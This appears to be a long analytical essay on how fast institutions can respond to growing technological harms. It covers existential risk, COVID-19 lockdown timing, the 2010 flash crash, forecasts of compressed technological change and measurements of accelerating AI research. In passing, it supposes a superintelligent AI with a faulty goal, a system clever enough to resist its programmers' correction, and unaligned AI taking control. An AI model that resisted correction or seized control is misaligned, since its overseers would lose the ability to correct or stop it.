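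Each assumption about learning is probably right for some harms. Gans notes that laboratory tests may miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. AI might discourage students by making essays pointless, or help them by giving each one a tutor, and nobody can find out which by studying the software alone. But before releasing an AI model, developers can test whether it gives useful instructions for making a weapon, a harm that would be much harder to reverse than discouraging students. So it makes sense to try AI in a few schools, but to wait for the results of the weapons test before releasing a model.

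The hardest cases are irreversible harms that appear only once a technology is widely used, because neither waiting nor small trials would reveal them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, and they call experiments in a few industries an important topic for future work. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The two models therefore conflict less than their main conclusions suggest.

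### Can people learn from a disaster that ends everything?

All these calculations assume that somebody is still there in the second period to use what people have learned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was concerned with disasters after which that might not be true. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an *existential risk* as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation would count, but a world war from which humanity eventually recovered would not.

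People have learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents partly by going through many of them. Bostrom argued that they cannot learn to manage existential risks this way, because nobody gets a second try. He called the reactive approach "unworkable" for such risks and wanted people to look for new threats and act before they arrive.

This conclusion rests on three assumptions besides the finality of extinction. The first is that people would learn too little from smaller disasters and laboratory tests, or learn it too late. The second is that people can predict the danger well enough to know what to prevent, though Wildavsky thought they rarely have such foresight. The third is that they are willing to act on the prediction. Bostrom observes that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

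People can anticipate a danger without any trial when the science is good enough. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists could not safely test this, but they calculated how quickly the heat would escape and concluded that the fire would not spread. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how very advanced AI systems would behave.

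### Learning from small versions

One reply to Bostrom is that small disasters can teach people about large ones. He partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of an enormous one. But he adds that most serious existential risks have no precedent.

Another of his own examples suggests that people can sometimes create a harmless precedent. Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive for controlling mice, and accidentally produced a virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but scientists learned from it that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. However, the researchers published their results, and someone could use them to design a weapon.

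A small version is useful only if it fails for the same reason as the large one. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI system that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. A much weaker system with the same faulty goal might use too much computer time, and its programmers could correct it. But because that system would be too weak to resist them, they could not learn from it whether the same correction would work on one clever enough to resist.

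The reply is therefore a strong answer to the claim that people can learn nothing about existential risks before it is too late. It is a much weaker defence of relying on trial and error, because people need some theory to judge which small failures resemble the large one.

### When precaution is irreversible

Precautions can close off options too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs may be irreversible, for example when it pays for equipment that can't be used for anything else. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing advanced AI, warns that governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules.

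This objection is especially serious for Bostrom because his definition of existential risk includes "crunches", in which human life continues but never reaches its potential. A worldwide ban that permanently stopped an important technology might therefore be an existential disaster itself. A government cannot avoid every irreversible risk by choosing the more cautious policy.

It is also hard to decide whether to wait when the possible harm is very large but unlikely. In the two-period example, waiting is better than deploying now whenever the average harm exceeds 10. If the possible harm is one million, a chance of just over 1 in 100,000 is enough to justify waiting. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small chance for an event that has never happened, so almost any frightening story could justify a delay. Bostrom reasonably says that decisions have to rest on the best estimate available,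 but applying this consistently also requires estimating the risks of delay.

The objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary delay. Waiting was worth 9 in the original example because people could still use the technology in the second period. If there were an even chance that the delay would become permanent, waiting would be worth only 4.5, and the harm below which deploying now is better would rise from 100 to 145. Waiting would still be better if the harm were 200. A delay with a fixed end and a research programme is worth more than one with neither, because people are more likely to learn something and to be free to act on it.

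## What happens when harm grows faster than the response?

After people learn that a technology is harmful, someone still has to choose a remedy and carry it out, and the harm may grow in the meantime. How fast a harm grows is separate from how severe it is.

Suppose one product injures 100 people a month, and the number doubles every two years. A second product injures only 10 people a month, but the number doubles every four months. The injuries are equally serious. After a year, the first product injures about 141 people a month and the second injures 80. The second becomes the bigger problem after about 16 months, and after two years the figures are 200 and 640. If the first product's injuries were twice as serious, the second would still become the bigger problem after about 21 months.

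### Growth during the response lag

A harm with doubling time *D* grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during a response lag of *L*. The table shows how many times larger the harm is when the remedy starts to work.

| Doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 512 |

If a harm's doubling time shortens, a country has to shorten its response time by the same proportion to keep the harm from growing more before it is corrected. A harm that doubles every two years and takes six years to correct grows eightfold in that time. If it doubled every four months, the country would have to correct it within one year to limit it to the same growth.

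When a harm has been doubling steadily for a long time, about half of its total damage so far was done in the most recent doubling time. A remedy that took effect one doubling time earlier would therefore have prevented about half of the damage.

The formula is only an illustration, and it gives unrealistic results over long periods. OSHA takes about seven years to issue an average workplace safety rule, and a harm that doubled every four months would grow about two million times in seven years. No real harm is likely to double for that long, because growth slows when few people are left to affect or when people start protecting themselves. Researchers have measured doubling times of a few months for some AI capabilities, but the harm from AI need not grow as fast as its capabilities.

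### Why a late correction can overshoot

A slow response can also end up too strong. Many people have made this mistake in an unfamiliar shower. The water stays cold, so they keep turning the tap, and a few seconds later it is far too hot.

Suppose an agency needs two new rules to stop a harm from growing, but does not know that two will be enough. It issues one on the first day of each month, starting in January, until the growth stops. Each rule takes three months to work, so the rule it issues in February has no effect until May. The harm is still growing in March and April, so the agency issues two more. By July all four are in force, twice as many as it needed. If each rule had worked within a month, the agency would have stopped at two.

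European governments added measures in much this way in early 2020, as Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) describe in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*. Nobody could judge a measure until its effects appeared in the data, so governments kept introducing stronger ones. Pellis and colleagues wanted even stronger action. But deciding this way will produce too many rules whenever the early ones would have been enough.

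An agency could instead plan for the size the harm will have reached when the remedy takes effect. This requires a forecast, and if the harm is growing fast, a wrong forecast can make the remedy far too large or too small. With a lag of 12 months, an agency that expects the harm to double every four months will prepare for eight times as much of it. If the harm actually doubles every six months, it will grow only fourfold, and the remedy will be twice as large as necessary. If it doubles every two years, the remedy will be nearly six times as large as necessary.

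### When problems pile up

An institution can also fall behind when no single harm is growing but new ones keep arriving. Suppose it can resolve one major problem a year. It will keep up if a new problem arrives every two years, but if five arrive every year, its backlog will grow by four a year and reach 40 after a decade. If it handles problems in the order they arrive, a new one will then wait about 40 years for its turn. The response lag grows every year, even though the staff work as quickly as before.

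An institution can be slow even when it keeps up on average, because problems do not arrive at regular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each takes exactly a year to resolve. If one arrives every two years on average, new problems will wait an average of about six months before anyone starts work on them. If nine arrive every ten years, the average wait will eventually be about four and a half years.

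This calculation overstates the difficulty in some ways, because it treats every problem as separate and equally important. A sensible agency would deal with the worst problems first, although it may struggle to tell which those are if all of them are new. One remedy can also solve several problems. The steamboat inspectors of 1852, for example, used the same pressure test to find boilers with many different faults. The agency could hire more people too, but it would need about five times as many to keep up with five problems a year.

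### Britain in March 2020

An epidemic is a natural test of the growth formula, because each infected person can infect several others. Pellis and colleagues estimated from European data that COVID-19 cases at first doubled about every three days. A new measure typically took nine days, or three doubling times, to show an effect, so the formula predicts that cases would grow eightfold in that time. The UK government advised people with symptoms to self-isolate from 13 March 2020. Daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold over the next nine days, and then their growth slowed.

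The formula fits anything that doubles steadily, so this agreement is less informative than the length of the lag. The UK was mainly testing people who needed hospital treatment, and an infected person usually took at least nine days to become that ill. Even a measure that worked immediately would have appeared to be failing for three doubling times. Pellis and colleagues also calculated that a hospital that made the immense effort to double its capacity would gain only three days.

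The official figures gave little sense of the danger. By 12 March the country had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not really imagine how quickly such small numbers would become very large. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated in *100,000 infections every day* that fewer than 1 percent of infected people were appearing in the reported cases. By the week of 16 to 23 March, the true number of new infections was approaching 100,000 a day.

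Officials were also unsure of the doubling time. On 18 March, Whitty sent the prime minister a paper, later included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, which assumed that numbers were doubling every five or six days. London had 800 intensive care beds and just over 100 were in use, so three more doublings would fill them in about 15 days. Two days later, *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), by the government's modelling group SPI-M-O, estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. If they doubled every three days, the beds would be full in nine days. The group expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, so it thought London would very probably run out of normal capacity whatever the government did.

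Some of the delay came from ordinary scientific caution. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson recalls that on 11 February his team at Imperial College London published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modellers did not include such estimates in their consensus statement until after 1 March, partly because they wanted comparable results from several independent groups. Ferguson also says that nobody formally compared the consequences of reacting too strongly with those of reacting too weakly. British planners had never prepared to suppress a pandemic for a long period, so the government had to consider the policy for the first time while infections were doubling.

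The national lockdown began on 23 March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (November 2025) that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to modelling the Inquiry cited, about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July 2020.

The figure matches a result in Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, from Imperial College. The researchers modelled how the virus spread among people of different ages, including those in care homes and hospitals. They fitted the model separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using records of deaths, tests and hospital patients, and surveys of antibodies in blood donors. Then they changed the lockdown date and ran the model again.

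| Start of lockdown | Estimated first-wave deaths in England | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In this model, starting a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, while starting a week later would have added about 84,000. The second figure is much larger because each further week of growth starts from a higher number of infections.

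The growth formula alone predicts an even larger benefit from acting earlier. Ferguson later estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that speed they would grow by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 in a week, so a lockdown a week earlier should have prevented about 70 percent of the deaths. Knock and colleagues found a reduction of 47 percent. One probable reason is that growth slowed in the last week before the lockdown, because people saw less of each other after the government advised social distancing on 16 March. Another is that the virus kept spreading in care homes during the lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler model of the growth in confirmed cases and estimated 74 percent fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths, which is closer to the formula's prediction.

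Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as established fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They are right to question the figure's precision. Nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done, and people might have obeyed it less strictly when far fewer had died. The Imperial study's estimates also changed between versions. An earlier version estimated that locking down sooner would have cut deaths from 36,700 to 15,700, and a later one raised the estimate of actual deaths by about a third.

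Other critics argue that infections were already falling before 23 March because of the earlier advice. If they are right, that advice caused some of the fall that the model attributes to the lockdown. Knock and colleagues found instead that only national lockdowns consistently made infections shrink. But they warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the count up to 1 July leaves out. Acting a week earlier would probably have prevented many thousands of deaths in the first wave, but the number could easily be 10,000 higher or lower than the Inquiry's.

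The Inquiry also thought that if the government had introduced its milder measures before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. This claim is harder to test than the estimate of deaths, but it follows from the same arithmetic, because a country with fewer infections has more time to see whether a mild measure works before its hospitals fill up.

Better information did not always make the government respond faster. By the autumn of 2020 it had far more testing and had already been through one wave, yet the Inquiry found that it again acted too late, despite warnings. It did better in 2021, when it delayed lifting restrictions because of the Delta variant. Learning officially from the pandemic took much longer. The government published its response to the Inquiry's report in March 2026, six years after the first lockdown began (UK government, 2026).

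A technology differs from a virus in ways that could make the response easier or harder. A new product spreads only as fast as companies can supply it and customers decide to use it, so its harm will usually take months or years to double, not days. A regulator may also be able to deal with a handful of suppliers instead of a whole population. But a technology has customers and owners who will resist restrictions, whereas almost nobody wanted the virus to spread. Officials also knew from the start that keeping people apart would slow the infection, and they may have no such remedy ready for a new kind of technological harm.

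### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Computers can do damage before people can meet to discuss it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of a major share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., and orders to buy a popular fund that follows the same index shrank to a quarter of their morning level. With so few buyers left, prices collapsed within minutes.

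At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the regulators' report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the pause eased some of the selling pressure and brought in more buyers. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause stopped the fall even though the exchange did not know its cause, and the program that had set off the crash kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

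The timing suggests that the pause probably caused the recovery, though one crash cannot prove it. The pause helped individual company shares much less, because they traded under different rules on different exchanges. Some sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

Finding out what had happened took far longer than the crash itself. The two federal regulators investigating it published preliminary findings after 12 days and a full report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that for the preliminary study alone they analysed data on more than 19 billion shares and the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day.

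The Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the two regulators, acted before the full report was ready. In June it approved a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price has moved by 10 percent in the previous five minutes, as CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. A halt of this kind can work within seconds because people have already made the slow decisions about what to measure, how large a change should trigger the halt and how long it should last. British ministers had made none of these decisions for a lockdown before March 2020.

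People can still choose the wrong settings for a trading halt. US share markets had a halt for very large falls, introduced after the 1987 crash, but the fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger it. An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. China introduced halts for its whole share market in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. The halts had closed the market early twice, and investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next one.

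Automatic halts suit a stock exchange unusually well. Prices provide a measure of trouble every fraction of a second, and the exchange can stop all trading in a contract at once. A short pause does little harm, and exchanges can even cancel some of the trades afterwards. Few technologies have all these advantages. Engineers could program a self-driving car service to stop taking passengers after a certain number of crashes, because crashes are easy to count and the company controls the cars. But a hospital that relied on an AI system could not switch it off without some risk to patients. And if a chatbot had already given thousands of people instructions for making a weapon, they would still have those instructions after the chatbot was switched off.

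## Would AI compress a century of change into a decade?

A stock exchange can stop a crash within seconds because people have prepared for that specific problem. Preparing would be much harder if dozens of new technologies arrived within a few years, each with its own problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably cause this. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once AI can do the work of human researchers.

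A *compressed transition* is a period in which decades of technological change happen within a few years. An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very rapid progress that would begin if AI systems did most of the research that improves AI. An intelligence explosion would make a compressed transition more likely, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not require AI to keep speeding up its own improvement.

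### How research could speed up so much

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same thinking, and estimate that it grows at least 25-fold a year.

This figure combines two trends. Developers keep finding ways to cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability, by about tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. The estimate is probably low if the trends continue, because developers could also use some of the gains to make models more capable.

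Growth this fast makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work in the first year and AI does 0.04.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 100 | |
| 2 | 104 | 1 | 105 | 5% |
| 3 | 108 | 25 | 133 | 27% |
| 4 | 112 | 625 | 737 | 454% |

In this example, AI effort grows 25-fold every year, but the total looks almost normal until the third year.

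Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress.

They think AI could easily exceed this rate. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer make training runs bigger, the other trends slow down, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Once AI research effort matched human effort, it would still grow about fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold in a decade. They think it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two.

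The weakest step is probably the assumption that thinking can replace other parts of research. Scientists also need laboratories, and some experiments take a long time however many people analyse the results. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with five years spent on thinking and five on waiting for trials. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, development would take five years, which is only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, researchers would also have to cut the waiting to one year.

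MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To be safe, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold. But that figure is a guess, and extra thinking won't shorten a trial that has to last five years.

They also point out that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so huge advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. This makes their forecast easier to fulfil but less informative about what governments would face. A century of progress concentrated in mathematics would cause very different problems from one that included new weapons, drugs and machines.

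### The twentieth century in ten years

To show what such speed would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent countries form within a year, and the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union all appear in less than eight months.

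If a century of change had been compressed into a decade, physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project to build the bomb would have started in October 1926, three months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. From then on, the world would have come close to nuclear war more than once a year on average.

If the last century's events had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real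 discussions and later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

### Why uneven acceleration is the problem

If people also thought, talked and learned ten times as fast, the missile crisis would presumably have ended the same way, only sooner. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

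Many political processes have a fixed or nearly fixed length. Americans elect a president every four years, however much has changed since the last election. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, because each government has to consult its ministries, bargain with the others and win support at home. If technology moved ten times as fast and the US workplace safety agency still took seven years to write a rule, technology would change as much in that time as it used to in seventy years.

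AI might speed up some steps in the response loop much more than others. Finding the cause of a harm is largely research, so AI could help a lot with that. But it would have done little to speed up slow political decisions like the one on reversing cameras.

The speed of detection can also depend on how fast children develop. A chemical that damages babies' brains may not have a clear effect until the children are at school. Doctors could analyse test results in seconds, but they would have to wait for the children to reach that age. By then, industry might have replaced the chemical with several newer ones.

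### Could people leave the problems to later AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an obvious objection to preparing now for problems other than *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend. Suppose AI becomes far more capable than any human. If it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. If it is not, it may take control, and preparations for the other problems will have achieved nothing. Alignment therefore seems to be the only problem worth working on today.

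They accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than people can, hiring many more people to search now would achieve little. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, because they expect it to arrive late, when AI advisers will be very capable, but they would still like at least a few people to become experts in it.

They reject relying on later AI for problems that arrive before AI can help with them. For example, somebody might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A more capable system built later could not simply restore democracy, because it would probably belong to whoever had taken power.

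Some opportunities to act will also disappear. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms may be hard to change once armies depend on the weapons. An agreement to share power is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will have it. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future wealth to a 20 percent chance of all of it, because even a fifth would be more than either has now. Once one of them was clearly winning, it would have little reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise would be very hard to make credible, which is a serious weakness in this example.

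Finally, good advice from AI helps only if officials can and will use it. Purchasing and privacy rules often prevent civil servants who handle sensitive information from using the most capable models. Others may distrust the advice or ignore it when they dislike the conclusion. Governments can start changing their rules and training their staff now.

These replies are convincing for problems that need political agreement or years of practice as well as knowledge. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that most of the new technologies may be ones nobody has imagined yet. If so, it is hard to tell whether the problems they cause will arrive too early for AI to solve.

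### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, and about every four months more recently.

By 2026 the best models were too good for METR's test, and in May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains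 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers. They have no similar way to check whether a research direction is promising, which may not be clear for years.

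The trend in METR's measurements is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

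Even if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles at a reliable rate, some doublings require more improvement than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

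Results from ordinary work are less impressive than those from tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved quickly, but in October they still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They were also much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring a model's training but 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run models.

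Naam uses figures like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had predicted. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that just extend METR's line. But the comparison covers only a few months, and OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October.

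### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic let it examine internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interview about 15 employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

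After October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

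Anthropic's own earlier figures were lower. In September it reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. A later report, on Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR's newer estimate uses more data, so it probably deserves more weight, but it is uncertain enough that the true figure could be 1.5 or 1.7.

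The result also depends on what Anthropic's recent progress is compared with. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR itself warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Most of the benchmark tasks also have answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved most on tasks of that kind.

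Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's employees thought AI had helped them much more than the company's overall progress suggests. In informal polls, their average estimate was that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company whose programmers write code 12 times as fast might still have to wait for computers to finish its experiments.

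The assessment supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI can make AI research faster. It does not test whether AI will also speed up research in chemistry or medicine, and a twofold acceleration at one company is far from a tenfold acceleration of technology as a whole.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

If AI speeds up research, that research may produce better AI, which speeds up research further. But new ideas get harder to find, so this loop can weaken with each round. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips.

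They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In the past, each doubling of research effort has come with roughly one doubling of *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Doubling that efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

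The estimated effect was below the threshold. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, and the company's engineers reported that a similarly recent model made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no productivity gain at the start, that is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive with AI.

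This calculation is from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing. The twelvefold gain in the October polls may not pass the threshold. It came from a newer model, which presumably had a higher score, so the gain per point could still be below 15 percent.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief or narrow. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. AI might also become extremely good at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. AI research could then speed up sharply without a similar change in the rest of the economy.

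*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, which grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. On this model, AI can improve quickly without a self-sustaining loop, and such a loop can start before progress visibly accelerates. A government that waited for a sudden jump in AI's abilities might therefore act late.

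Nobody knows whether something else will soon slow AI down. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following year, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues mention shortages of chips, power, data and money as possible bottlenecks, along with local opposition to data centres. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

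### Comparing the clocks

The European Union's AI Act shows how far AI can advance while a government makes one law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, so legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations.

The Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for new general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The last two years of the delay were a planned transition that gave companies and officials time to prepare, so slow negotiation explains only part of it.

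These enforcement powers came a little over five years after the proposal, which is enough time for about ten doublings of METR's time horizon at its average rate since 2019. The table compares this with other processes and shows how many doublings each would span at the recent rate.

| Process | Length | Doublings at the rate since 2019 | Doublings at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first 737 MAX crash to the approved repair | 25 months | 4 | 6 |
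| One US presidential term | 4 years | 7 | 12 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | 10 | 16 |
| An average US workplace safety standard | 7 years | 13 | 21 |

Ten doublings increase the time horizon about a thousandfold. The higher numbers in the last column depend on the recent rate continuing for several years, which is uncertain.

### Why a capability measure is not a measure of harm

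A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, so we can't conclude from it that AI did a thousand times as much harm in 2026 as in 2021. Harm also depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for and how well others can defend themselves. People may adopt AI much more slowly than it improves.

Suppose criminals use AI to attempt 1,000 frauds a month and 1 percent succeed, leaving 10 victims. If a better model raises the success rate to 2 percent, there will be 20 victims. But if the old model becomes cheap enough for criminals to make ten times as many attempts, there will be 100 victims even though the model hasn't improved. If banks learn to stop most of these frauds, the number of victims could fall even while the models get better.

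The risk of harm can also grow faster than AI's abilities. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If AI gives a criminal a 50 percent chance of completing each step, he has about a 0.1 percent chance of completing all ten. If a better model raises his chance at each step to 90 percent, which is less than double, his chance of making the weapon rises to about 35 percent, which is more than 350 times as high.

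METR's doubling time therefore cannot be used directly in the formula for harm that grows during a response lag. Governments would need to measure the harm itself, such as the number of successful frauds. A weapon that nobody has yet made has caused no harm to measure, so they would have to judge the danger from tests of what AI can do.

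## Could slow adoption or AI-assisted defence keep adaptation workable?

Institutions may have more time than the pace of AI research suggests if people adopt AI slowly, if defenders benefit from it too, or if governments act on early signs of danger.

### How quickly do people adopt AI?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly.

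*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into stages. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into a product. In *diffusion*, people and organisations adopt the product and change how they work. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which made AI code editors possible. Some people now use these editors to create simple apps, and in time software might be tailored to each user. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only invention.

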